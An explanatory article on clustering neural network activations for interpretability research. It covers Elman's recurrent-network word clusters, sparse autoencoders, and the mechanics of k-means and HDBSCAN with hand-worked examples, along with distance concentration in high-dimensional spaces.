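# Clustering neural network activations with k-means and HDBSCAN

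## Activation vectors and the purpose of clustering them

Clustering neural network activations is a technique for studying what a trained network has learned. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers that one layer computes for each input (its activation vector), and uses an algorithm to group similar vectors. If every text in a group mentions a date, the network may distinguish such texts internally, and the researcher can discover this without deciding beforehand to look for dates. Most such studies use either k-means, which divides all the vectors among a fixed number of groups, or HDBSCAN, which keeps the dense groups and leaves the remaining vectors unassigned. The technique is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs.

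### What an activation vector is

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a vector of 768 numbers specifies a point in a 768-dimensional space. Clustering algorithms group activation vectors using distances between points in this space.

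Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token. Every layer adds something to that running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

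Here Attn is the attention step, which mostly brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after adding the attention output. Because of attention, the vector at the word "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each of its twelve layers, so an article of 1,000 tokens yields 12,000 vectors. In larger models, each vector has several thousand entries. Nobody can read such vectors directly, and an ordinary collection of text produces millions of them.

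### Elman's nouns and verbs

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a sequence. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in with each new item. A program used a 29-word vocabulary to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and joined them into one stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between sentences. Elman coded each word as a string of 31 digits, all zeros except for a single 1 at that word's own position. The code for "man" had no more in common with the code for "woman" than with the code for "smash", so the network could learn which words were alike only from their order.

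After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the network, ran the stream through it again and saved the vector of 150 numbers in the hidden layer (the layer between input and output) at every word. He averaged the vectors for each word, then gave the 29 averages to a hierarchical clustering algorithm, which joins the closest items first and keeps joining groups until they form a single tree. Elman had given the network no labels for word categories, but the top split in the tree separated verbs from nouns. Verbs divided further into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. Nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included separate groups for food and breakable objects.

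We would expect this from a network trained to predict the next word, because words with the same likely successors require the same output, and similar hidden vectors are an easy way to produce it.

Elman noted in a footnote that, as Tony Plate had pointed out to him, the averaging alone could create the tree. The hidden vector depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and nouns of one class tend to follow the same words, so their averages would resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered every occurrence separately, without averaging. The tree kept its shape, and no occurrence of one word landed in another word's branch.

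That check deals with the averaging but does not fully answer Plate's point. An untrained network also receives a distinct code for each word and a trace of the words before it, so its vectors might group too. Running the same clustering before training would test this directly, but Elman does not report doing so. His follow-up experiment shows how much the preceding words can affect the grouping. He replaced "man" everywhere with an invented word, "zog", whose code the network had never received, and ran the new sentences through with no further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The network had learned nothing about that code, so the placement must have come from context.

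Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that the clusters of hidden vectors carried information about the whole path taken so far when that path mattered for prediction. Chater and Conkey, in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), clustered hidden units in several ways and got similar results each time, and noted that the clusters appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. The word classes therefore didn't depend on one clustering algorithm, but a researcher could probably have found similar classes without a network by counting which words occur next to each other.

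### The steps that studies share

Elman's procedure already contains most of what later studies do, whatever network and algorithm they use:

1. Collect vectors from a chosen layer over a chosen set of inputs. A pattern that is missing from the inputs cannot appear among the clusters.
2. Prepare the vectors. Researchers may average them, subtract the overall mean, rescale each to length one or reduce the number of dimensions. Plate's objection was about this step.
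3. Run the clustering algorithm.
4. Read the members of each cluster and write down what they have in common.
5. Test that description, preferably on inputs that played no part in writing it.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) follows this order for single neurons in image networks. It collects the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly and groups them with a hierarchical method, choosing the number of groups by a score for how compact and well separated they are. It then forms a hypothesis for each group about what the neuron responds to, and tests these hypotheses in a separate verification stage.

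### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time, which would otherwise be simpler than clustering. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A high value from that neuron could mean that any of the three is in the picture.

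Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and a common assumption ties each feature to a direction in activation space. Adding more of that direction to a vector then strengthens the property, and the vector's extent along the direction measures how strongly the property is present. On this view an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

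h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φ stands for a direction and α for its strength on the given input. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They list counterexamples in which a network represents something through a nonlinear structure or through several interacting subspaces.

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents far more features than its activation space has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could use these for its features, though the features would interfere with one another somewhat and each neuron would take part in many of them. This would explain polysemantic neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even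 though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool built on these two ideas. It is a small separate network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each nonzero number stands for an active SAE feature. The decoder multiplies each of these numbers by its feature's direction, called the decoder direction, and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. In its basic form, training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) examines a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 features, or 32 for each number in the activation vector.

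An SAE can assign several features to the same vector, while k-means and HDBSCAN put it in at most one cluster. For example, a token that is French, a verb and part of a recipe could activate three SAE features.

### What gets clustered

Researchers most often cluster the activation vectors themselves, and they have to decide what each vector should represent. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) clusters both the vectors for single tokens and the single vector that some models use to summarise a whole input. It uses k-means with 1,000 clusters for the tokens and 50 for the summaries, on the reasoning that token vectors are finer-grained. *SCALEX* (2025) takes one vector per caption from inside an image generator and proposes grouping them with HDBSCAN, then using a language model to summarise each group. The aim is to find biases that nobody had thought to look for.

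Other studies cluster the causes of an activation. Bağcı and colleagues take the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and compute how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. A unit's contribution is its activation times its connection weight. They rescale these contribution vectors to length one before applying HDBSCAN, so that the clusters depend on which units contributed rather than how strongly. If dogs and violins activate the neuron through different units in the previous layer, they should fall into different clusters even though the neuron's value is the same for both.

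An SAE's decoder directions are also vectors, so they can be clustered, and the clustering itself needs no inputs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and counts the dimensions needed to capture 80 per cent of the variation in each group with more than three members. The median group had 2.18 times as many members as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B, which suggests that several SAE features often divide up one underlying structure. Because these clusters group features that write to similar parts of the residual stream, findings about them may not apply to clusters of similar inputs, and vice versa.

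### Three questions about any cluster

Clustering can impose groups that aren't in the data. K-means set to find fifty clusters returns fifty, even from a shapeless cloud of points. HDBSCAN can also split data too finely. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses HDBSCAN to group a feature's inputs by the internal pathway that activates the feature, and describes one feature for colours, mostly of clothing. With the chosen settings, HDBSCAN split this feature's inputs into groups such as white clothing and green or black boxes and bags, and discarded white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. Treating all the inputs as one cluster gave a clearer interpretation.

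Theory can help answer this question by predicting what an algorithm returns when the data contain no clusters. Repeated runs, comparisons with random groupings and tests with a known answer also help. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) contains a test with a known answer. It injects 100 concepts into a model's activations, one at a time, at each of ten positions in the prompt, and records the residual stream at the last token. In all three model families, the recorded vectors largely overlap up to a certain layer, then form ten separate groups at the next layer, one per position. K-means recovers the positions far more accurately at that layer than one layer earlier, where its accuracy is already above chance.

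Natural text seldom comes with known correct clusters, so researchers have to use random controls instead. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B with a relative of k-means that fits low-dimensional subspaces instead of centroids. He looked for groups whose combined activity traced a triangle or a similar shape with a few corners, and found 13. When he applied the same geometric screen to random groups of matching sizes, three passed. Levinson then tested whether a token's position within the shape predicted the model's next word better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random ones did. This is encouraging, but three controls are very few. If the five passes were distributed at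 random among the 16 groups, there would be a nearly 30% chance that none of them fell on a control.

One test of a cluster is whether a person can name what its members share. People can find a theme in almost any short list, so a name that sounds right to whoever wrote it is weak evidence. Studies provide stronger evidence when they ask people or models to apply the name to examples they have not seen. Levinson had one language model label the corners of each shape and a second model match held-out passages to the labels. For five of the 13 groups, accuracy fell below even a lenient threshold. Such a failure may mean that the members share nothing meaningful, or that the network relies on a distinction people have no word for.

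A cluster shows that information is present in a layer, but later layers may not use it. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation vector, for instance by pushing it towards another cluster, and checks whether the output changes as the cluster's name implies. When Levinson pushed Gemma's activations towards a chosen corner, the eight groups with usable labels scored between 0.118 and 0.419 for matching the intended description, while the random control groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only one real group, apparently organised by grammatical person, scored higher than every control and had also passed the prediction test.

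Pushing along a well-named direction may also affect the model's output differently from one context to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many different contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction across contexts, even among those that were readable and influenced the output.

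## How k-means and HDBSCAN work, with one worked example

K-means and HDBSCAN define clusters differently. In k-means, each cluster has a centroid, which is the mean of its vectors, and each vector belongs to the cluster with the nearest centroid. HDBSCAN defines a cluster as a region where vectors lie close together, surrounded by emptier space.

We can work through both algorithms by hand on eight numbers: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30. Each number stands for an activation vector with a single entry, and the distance between two vectors is the difference between their numbers. Most people would see a group of three, a group of four and a stray point at 30. Activation vectors in a real network are longer, which makes each distance slower to compute but doesn't change the steps.

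### K-means

The researcher first chooses k, the number of clusters. K-means then looks for the k centroids that minimise the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centroid:

φ = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖²

Here ‖x − c‖ is the distance between vector x and centroid c. Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for two clusters, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. Most software therefore uses Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it:

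1. Choose k starting centroids, for instance k of the vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the vectors in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise φ. Step 2 gives each vector the smallest squared distance available. For step 3, take a cluster S of |S| vectors with mean m. For any other position z,

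Σ‖x − z‖² = Σ‖x − m‖² + |S| · ‖m − z‖²

so placing the centroid anywhere but the mean only adds error. There are finitely many ways to divide n vectors among k clusters, so the algorithm always stops. It may stop at a local optimum, an arrangement that neither step can improve even though a better one exists.

With k = 3, the best centroids for the eight points are 1, 11.5 and 30. The group of three adds 2 to the error, the group of four adds 5 and the stray point adds 0, for a total of 7.

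With k = 2, two of those clusters have to merge. The identity above gives the price of merging clusters A and B:

increase in φ = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Merging the group of three with the group of four adds 12/7 × 10.5² = 189, for a total of 196. Merging 30 with the group of four adds 4/5 × 18.5² = 273.8, for a total of 280.8. The best two-cluster solution therefore puts 30 in one cluster and the other seven points in another, with a centroid at 7, where there are no points. Because k-means squares distances, one distant point can outweigh the gap between two obvious groups.

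Lloyd's algorithm often misses this solution. If it starts with centroids at 0 and 10, the boundary between them is at 5, and the centroids move to 1 and 15.2. The boundary moves to 8.1, no point changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with an error of 280.8. Of the 28 possible pairs of starting points, at least 16 end with this split and at most nine reach the lowest error, 196. The rest stop with a boundary between 11 and 12 and an error of about 315.5. A person might well prefer the split after 2 to the one with the lowest error, so a lower φ doesn't guarantee a more meaningful grouping.

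Arthur and Vassilvitskii's k-means++ picks the first starting point uniformly at random, then picks each further point x with probability proportional to D(x)², the squared distance from x to the nearest starting point so far. Suppose the first pick is 11. The squared distances from 11 to the other points add up to 669, and 30 accounts for 361 of that, so it becomes the second starting point 54% of the time. Averaged over all first picks, k-means++ gives Lloyd's algorithm about a 62% chance of reaching 196, against roughly 30% with uniform picks. In this example, that makes it more likely to give the outlier its own centroid.

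Arthur and Vassilvitskii prove that the expected error after seeding alone is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible error. For k = 1,000 that factor is about 71, so the guarantee is loose, but uniform seeding has no such guarantee. In their tests on one synthetic and three real datasets, their seeding substantially improved both accuracy and running time. However, each pick depends on the previous ones, so the seeding needs k full passes through the data, which *Fast and Provably Good Seedings for k-Means* identifies as an obstacle for very large datasets. Researchers also commonly run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest φ.

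### The shape and size of k-means clusters

A vector x is at least as close to centroid a as to centroid b when

2x · (b − a) ≤ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

The squared length of x cancels out, so the boundary is flat, which makes it a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. A cluster's cell is the region on its centroid's side of every boundary. This cell is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. K-means therefore cannot put a ring in one cluster and the group it surrounds in another, and it usually splits a long curved band into several clusters.

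The boundary also lies halfway between the two centroids, however wide the groups are. If a wide group around 0 extends to 7 and a narrow group sits at 10, a boundary near 5 puts the wide group's points between about 5 and 7 in the narrow group's cluster. K-means therefore works best when groups have a similar spread.

The number of vectors in each group also affects how k-means divides them. Suppose that 1,000 vectors lie evenly along an interval of length 4, three more lie packed together 10 units from its middle, and k is 2. Giving the three vectors their own cluster leaves an error of about 1,333. Cutting the interval in half and adding the three vectors to the nearer half leaves about 575. K-means therefore splits the large group, even though it may have no internal structure, and combines the small group with one of the halves. When applied to activations, k-means can thus merge a rare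 but distinct input pattern with a common one.

K-means also assigns every vector to a cluster. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) calls this partitioning and reserves the word clustering for methods that can leave points out. McInnes and Healy argue that exploratory work needs a method that makes it obvious when the data contain no clear groups, and k-means does not do this. After running k-means, a researcher can discard the vectors farthest from their centroids, but has to choose a cutoff.

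### Mini-batches and unit-length vectors

One round of Lloyd's algorithm compares every vector with every centroid. Mini-batch k-means avoids going through the full dataset each time. It draws a small random batch, assigns the vectors in it to their nearest centroids, and moves each of those centroids a little way towards its new members:

c ← c + (x − c) / N

where N is the number of vectors that the centroid has received so far, including x. If a centroid at 1 has received three vectors and now receives a fourth at 5, it moves to 1 + 4/4 = 2. Each centroid is then the running mean of everything it has received, including vectors that would now be closer to another centroid. The result is usually slightly worse than a full run, but it takes far less time, and the vectors needn't all fit in memory.

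Another version, spherical k-means, compares directions. It rescales every vector to length one. For two vectors of length one at angle θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, so the nearest centroid is the one at the smallest angle. The mean of several unit vectors is generally shorter than one, so the algorithm also rescales each centroid after updating it. Given the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1) and k = 2, ordinary k-means groups (1, 0) with (0, 1) because both are short, while spherical k-means groups (1, 0) with (10, 0) because they point the same way. Spherical k-means suits the assumption that features are directions, but it discards any information in a vector's length.

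### HDBSCAN: from distance to density

HDBSCAN is based on an older method, DBSCAN, in which the user sets a radius ε and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within ε counts as dense. DBSCAN links dense points that lie within ε of each other and returns each linked set as a cluster. It uses the same ε for the whole dataset, so it has trouble when some groups are tighter than others. A radius small enough to separate tight groups may break up a loose one.

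*Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced HDBSCAN, which covers every value of ε at once and keeps the groups that last over a wide range. Statisticians had already defined clusters similarly, as the connected regions where the data's density f(x) is at least λ. As λ rises, these regions shrink, split and eventually vanish, and a tree can record the sequence. HDBSCAN estimates this tree from a finite sample.

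It starts with each point's **core distance**, the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. In the example, take m = 2 and leave the point itself out of the count. The core distance of 1 is 1, because both 0 and 2 lie one unit away. The core distance of 0 is 2, the distance to its second neighbour. Altogether:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

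The next step replaces ordinary distance with **mutual reachability distance**, the largest of the two core distances and the distance between the points:

d_mreach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

The mutual reachability distance between 2 and 10 is max{2, 2, 8} = 8, the same as the ordinary distance. Between 13 and 30 it is max{2, 18, 17} = 18, one more than the ordinary distance. Distances between points in dense areas mostly stay the same, while isolated points move farther from the others.

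This adjustment deals with a weakness of single linkage, the simplest hierarchical method, which joins two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. A few stray points between two groups can therefore join them too early. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes that without the density adjustment, HDBSCAN builds the same tree as single linkage. When m is small, the adjustment only partly prevents early joins. With m = 2, adding one point at 6 would still make the two groups join at a distance of 4 instead of 8.

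### Building and condensing the tree

Suppose a line connects every pair of points, with a length equal to their mutual reachability distance. Lowering a threshold and deleting all longer lines would break the points into smaller and smaller groups. HDBSCAN keeps only a **minimum spanning tree**, the set of n − 1 lines that connects all the points with the smallest total length, because deleting lines from this tree produces the same groups as deleting them from the full set.

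For the example, the tree has seven lines. The line between 11 and 12 has length 1. Four have length 2: 0–1, 1–2, 10–11 and 12–13. The line 2–10 has length 8 and 13–30 has length 18. As the threshold falls, the hierarchy unfolds like this:

| Threshold | Connected groups |
|---|---|
| 18 or more | all eight points |
| 8 to just under 18 | {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13}, with 30 alone |
| 2 to just under 8 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 13}, with 30 alone |
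| 1 to just under 2 | {11, 12}, with every other point alone |
| below 1 | every point alone |

On a real dataset, this hierarchy has one level for each distinct line length, and at most levels a cluster only loses a point or two. HDBSCAN therefore condenses the hierarchy using the **minimum cluster size**. When a cluster breaks up and only one piece has at least this many points, that piece continues as the same cluster and the remaining points drop out. If two or more pieces are large enough, HDBSCAN records a true split and starts a new cluster for each. If no piece is large enough, the cluster ends.

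With a minimum cluster size of 3, the point 30 drops out at distance 18, and the other seven points remain the same cluster. At distance 8 they divide into {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 13}, which is a true split. Both new clusters end at distance 2, since the largest remaining piece, {11, 12}, has only two members. The condensed tree therefore contains three clusters, the root and these two.

### Choosing which clusters to return

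The clusters in the condensed tree are nested, so HDBSCAN still has to choose a set that doesn't overlap. It gives each one a **stability** score that measures how many points stay in it and for how long. The scale is λ = 1/distance, which rises with density:

stability(C) = Σ (λ_p − λ_birth)

The sum runs over the points p in the cluster. λ_birth is the value at which the cluster split off from its parent, and λ_p is the value at which point p leaves it. Both groups in the example begin at λ = 1/8 and lose all their members at λ = 1/2, so the group of three scores 3 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 1.125 and the group of four scores 4 × 0.375 = 1.5.

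HDBSCAN works up from the bottom of the tree. At each parent, it compares the parent's stability with the best total from the clusters beneath it and keeps whichever is larger. Campello and colleagues show that this finds the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total stability. They exclude the root because selecting it would make the whole dataset one cluster. In the example, HDBSCAN therefore returns the two groups and labels 30 as noise. Including the root would not change this result, because its stability, measured from λ = 0, is 7/8 + 1/18, or about 0.93, compared with a total of 2.625 for its children.

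In a larger example, a cluster of 100 points appears at distance 10 and splits at distance 4 into two halves of 50. Its stability is 100 × (1/4 − 1/10) = 15. If the halves last until distance 3, they score about 4.2 each, or 8.3 together, and HDBSCAN keeps the parent. If they last until distance 2, they score 12.5 each, or 25 together, and HDBSCAN returns the halves. They score higher than the parent even though they last for only two units of distance and the parent lasts for six, because stability is measured in 1/distance, which changes faster at small distances.

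HDBSCAN doesn't require the user to set the number of clusters. It can find clusters with different densities and non-convex shapes, but it may leave much of the data unassigned.

### HDBSCAN's main settings

Most researchers use the implementations in two Python libraries, scikit-learn and hdbscan, which both call m `min_samples`. A higher value averages over a larger neighbourhood, so it smooths out small fluctuations in density and usually turns more points into noise. It can also erase small groups. With m = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of each point in {0, 1, 2} is the point at 10, across the gap, so their core distances rise to 10, 9 and 8. The three points then drop out one at a time as the threshold falls, so there is no true split. Only the root remains, and all eight points become noise. Raising the minimum cluster size to 4 has the same effect, because the group of three is then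 too small to count as a cluster.

Campello and colleagues suggest using one number for both the minimum cluster size and `min_samples`, and both libraries do so unless the user specifies otherwise. But according to scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* documentation, its `min_samples` includes the point itself and hdbscan's does not, so a user has to add one in scikit-learn to get the same result. hdbscan's *API Reference* contradicts this, describing its setting as including the point. However, hdbscan's tutorial supports scikit-learn's account, because for a value of five it draws the core distance out to the sixth-nearest point, counting the point itself. If that account is right, setting only the minimum cluster size to 3 makes scikit-learn return the two groups in the example, while hdbscan labels everything as noise unless `min_samples` is also set to 2.

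HDBSCAN does not separate clusters at distances below `cluster_selection_epsilon`. If {10, 11, 12, 13} were part of a larger dataset and split again at distance 2, a threshold of 5 would undo that split but keep the one at distance 8. This helps when dense areas break into many tiny clusters that a researcher would rather treat as one.

With the "leaf" option, HDBSCAN selects the clusters at the bottom of the condensed tree, regardless of their parents' stability. In the 100-point case, it would return the two halves even if they vanished at distance 3. The resulting clusters tend to be smaller and more uniform. The option makes no difference to the eight points, since both groups are already at the bottom. A separate setting, `allow_single_cluster`, lets HDBSCAN return the root, which it otherwise never does.

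Both libraries also report a membership strength for each point, as `probabilities_`. Noise points get 0. Within a cluster, a point's strength is its λ_p divided by the highest λ_p in that cluster. All seven clustered points in the example leave at λ = 0.5, so each has strength 1. A ninth point at 16 would join the group of four at distance 4, so it would leave at λ = 0.25 and get a strength of 0.5. That means the point drops out at half the density at which the last members do, not that it has a 50% chance of belonging to the cluster, despite the name `probabilities_`.

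### Time, memory and new vectors

For n vectors with d entries each, one round of Lloyd's algorithm takes time proportional to nkd, and so does k-means++ seeding. Besides the data, k-means mainly stores the k centroids. Campello and colleagues' version of HDBSCAN takes time proportional to dn² because it computes the distance between every pair of vectors. Computing these distances as needed keeps memory proportional to dn, but a precomputed distance table holds n² numbers. For a million vectors, that table would take about four terabytes at four bytes per number.

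Each round of k-means compares every vector with k centroids, whereas basic HDBSCAN compares every vector with all the others. With a million vectors and k = 1,000, a k-means round makes about a thousandth as many comparisons as HDBSCAN, though k-means needs several rounds.

McInnes and Healy speed up HDBSCAN by sorting the points into a tree of regions, so that a search for a point's neighbours can skip regions that are too far away. They argue that the average running time for n points should grow roughly as n log n. The speedup depends on the data, and one neighbour search that they cite has a worst-case bound proportional to c¹⁶n, where c is the largest factor by which the number of points in a ball can grow when its radius doubles. For data that fill ten dimensions evenly, c is near 2¹⁰ and c¹⁶ is near 2¹⁶⁰, so the bound is too large to be a useful guide to speed. Such trees work best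 in low dimensions, which is one reason researchers often reduce the dimensions of activation vectors before running HDBSCAN.

K-means can also label vectors that arrive after the clustering, by assigning each one to the nearest centroid. HDBSCAN has no such rule, because a cluster can have any shape and no single point represents it. Scikit-learn's version can't label new vectors, but the hdbscan library can store extra data during clustering and use it to estimate where a new vector would fall in the existing tree.

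The two methods treat a new point at 21 differently. With k = 3, k-means assigns it to the cluster centered at 30, which is 9 units away, because the centroid at 11.5 is 9.5 away. Under HDBSCAN, its core distance is 9, so as the distance threshold falls, it would drop out as noise before the two groups separate at 8. An interpretability study that names its clusters on one set of texts and tests the names on another needs a rule for assigning new vectors to clusters, and must decide how to handle vectors that match none.

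### Agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion

Agglomerative clustering is the bottom-up method behind Elman's tree of nouns and verbs. With Ward's criterion, each step merges the two clusters whose merger raises the total squared error least, as calculated by the formula above. On the eight points, the mergers inside the two obvious groups raise the error by 7 in total. Joining those groups raises it by 189, and adding the stray point, 30, raises it by 462.9. Cutting the tree at three clusters gives the two groups and the stray point. Cutting it at two isolates 30, as the best k-means solution does. Like k-means, Ward's method favors compact groups and is sensitive to outliers. Because it never undoes a merger, it won't always find the lowest error for a given number of clusters. But it needs no random starting points, and one run gives a clustering for every number of clusters. The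 usual algorithms take time proportional to at least n², which limits the method to moderately sized samples.

### Leader clustering and Exemplar Partitioning

Leader clustering goes through the data once. The first vector becomes a stored example, or leader. Each later vector joins the nearest leader if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a new leader. The user chooses the distance, which affects how many clusters form. The result also depends on the order of the data. With a distance of 2 and the eight points in increasing order, the leaders are 0, 10, 13 and 30, with 13 becoming a leader because it is three units from 10. If 11 arrives before 10, it becomes the leader for all of 10, 11, 12 and 13, which leaves three clusters instead of four.

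Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapts this method to language model activations. Before clustering, Exemplar Partitioning uses a sample of activations to estimate a common centre μ. It subtracts μ from every vector and rescales the result to length one:

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

It then measures the distance between two vectors using the cosine of the angle between them. Without the subtraction, almost any two residual-stream vectors would look similar, because they share a large common component.

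The method also uses this sample to set the distance threshold. The researcher chooses a percentile p, and the threshold is the p-th percentile of the distances between pairs of sampled vectors, averaged over batches. At p = 1, about 1% of random pairs lie within the threshold. A smaller p produces more clusters, which Rumbelow calls regions, and makes them tighter. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions, p = 2 gave 5,129 and p = 1 gave 20,295.

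Construction then runs in batches. Each vector within the threshold of an existing exemplar joins the nearest one, and leader clustering on the remaining vectors creates new exemplars. The process stops when a full batch produces no new exemplars. Rumbelow's released dictionaries use batches of 16,384 vectors.

During construction, Rumbelow avoids the more common design of representing each region by the running mean of its members, because a mean may be a vector that the model never produces, which makes it hard to interpret. The mean also moves as the region grows, which changes which vectors it attracts later. Rumbelow found that this often led to enormous regions that absorbed most of the data as their means drifted towards the overall average.

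A short calculation suggests why a large region attracts still more members when it is represented by their mean. Suppose that all vectors have length one and that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.25. Averaging many vectors cancels out what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share, so the cosine similarity between a new vector and the mean is close to √0.25 = 0.5. The new vector is therefore more similar to the mean of a large region than to any single vector. A region represented by a fixed exemplar doesn't gain this advantage as it grows.

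Each fixed exemplar also comes from a known prompt. A researcher can run that prompt again and find the region its activation falls in at another layer or in another model. The researcher can then compare the two sets of regions without aligning their coordinates. Exemplar Partitioning stores each region's mean only for later use, such as describing the region or intervening on the model.

After construction, a new vector is assigned to the region of its nearest exemplar. The threshold no longer applies, so even an activation unlike anything in the original data gets a region, as it would under k-means.

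## Theory of distance and density in high-dimensional activations

When vectors have hundreds of entries, most pairs can be almost equally far apart, unlike the eight numbers in the worked example. This causes more trouble for HDBSCAN than for k-means, because HDBSCAN has to recognise dense regions from the distances between individual vectors.

### Distance concentration

Consider vectors whose d coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two such vectors, so a typical distance is about √(2d). Unusually large and small differences in single coordinates mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the distance stays near 1 whatever d is. Relative to the mean, the spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(2d):

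| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

This effect is called distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for it. Let D be the distance from a random query point to a random data point. Suppose that for some power p > 0,

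Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0

as the number of dimensions grows. Then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest goes to 1. The theorem assumes a fixed number of data points and a query drawn independently of them. For the normal vectors above and p = 2, the ratio is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which does go to zero. The coordinates needn't be independent, and the paper includes correlated examples that concentrate too.

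Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. If the nearest and farthest distances converge, the ratio goes to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the mean of Dᵖ to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. So if the ratio stays above zero, near and far points remain distinguishable in any number of dimensions.

The theorem does not give the speed of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues measured it in simulations with a million evenly spread points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In ten dimensions the factor was around ten, and in 20 dimensions it was four.

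They also describe an exception that matters for clustering. If the data form tight groups and the query falls inside one of them, that group stays clearly nearer than the others. Which point in the group is nearest means little, but a clustering algorithm only needs to find the right group. The exception does not cover a query that falls outside every group, whose nearest group may be as arbitrary as its nearest point. This is a reason to distrust the labels k-means gives to vectors unlike any it was fitted on.

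### Correlation and effective dimension

The coordinates of real activation vectors are correlated, so a dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe it, can be far below the number recorded. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets have low intrinsic dimension, and that their distances therefore concentrate much less.

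For normally distributed data, we can calculate how much less. Let v₁, v₂, … be the variances along the data's principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The ratio in the theorem is then 2/D_eff, where

D_eff = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

If 768-dimensional vectors vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the rest, D_eff is 20 and the spread of distances is about 16% of the mean, compared with 2.6% if they varied equally along all 768.

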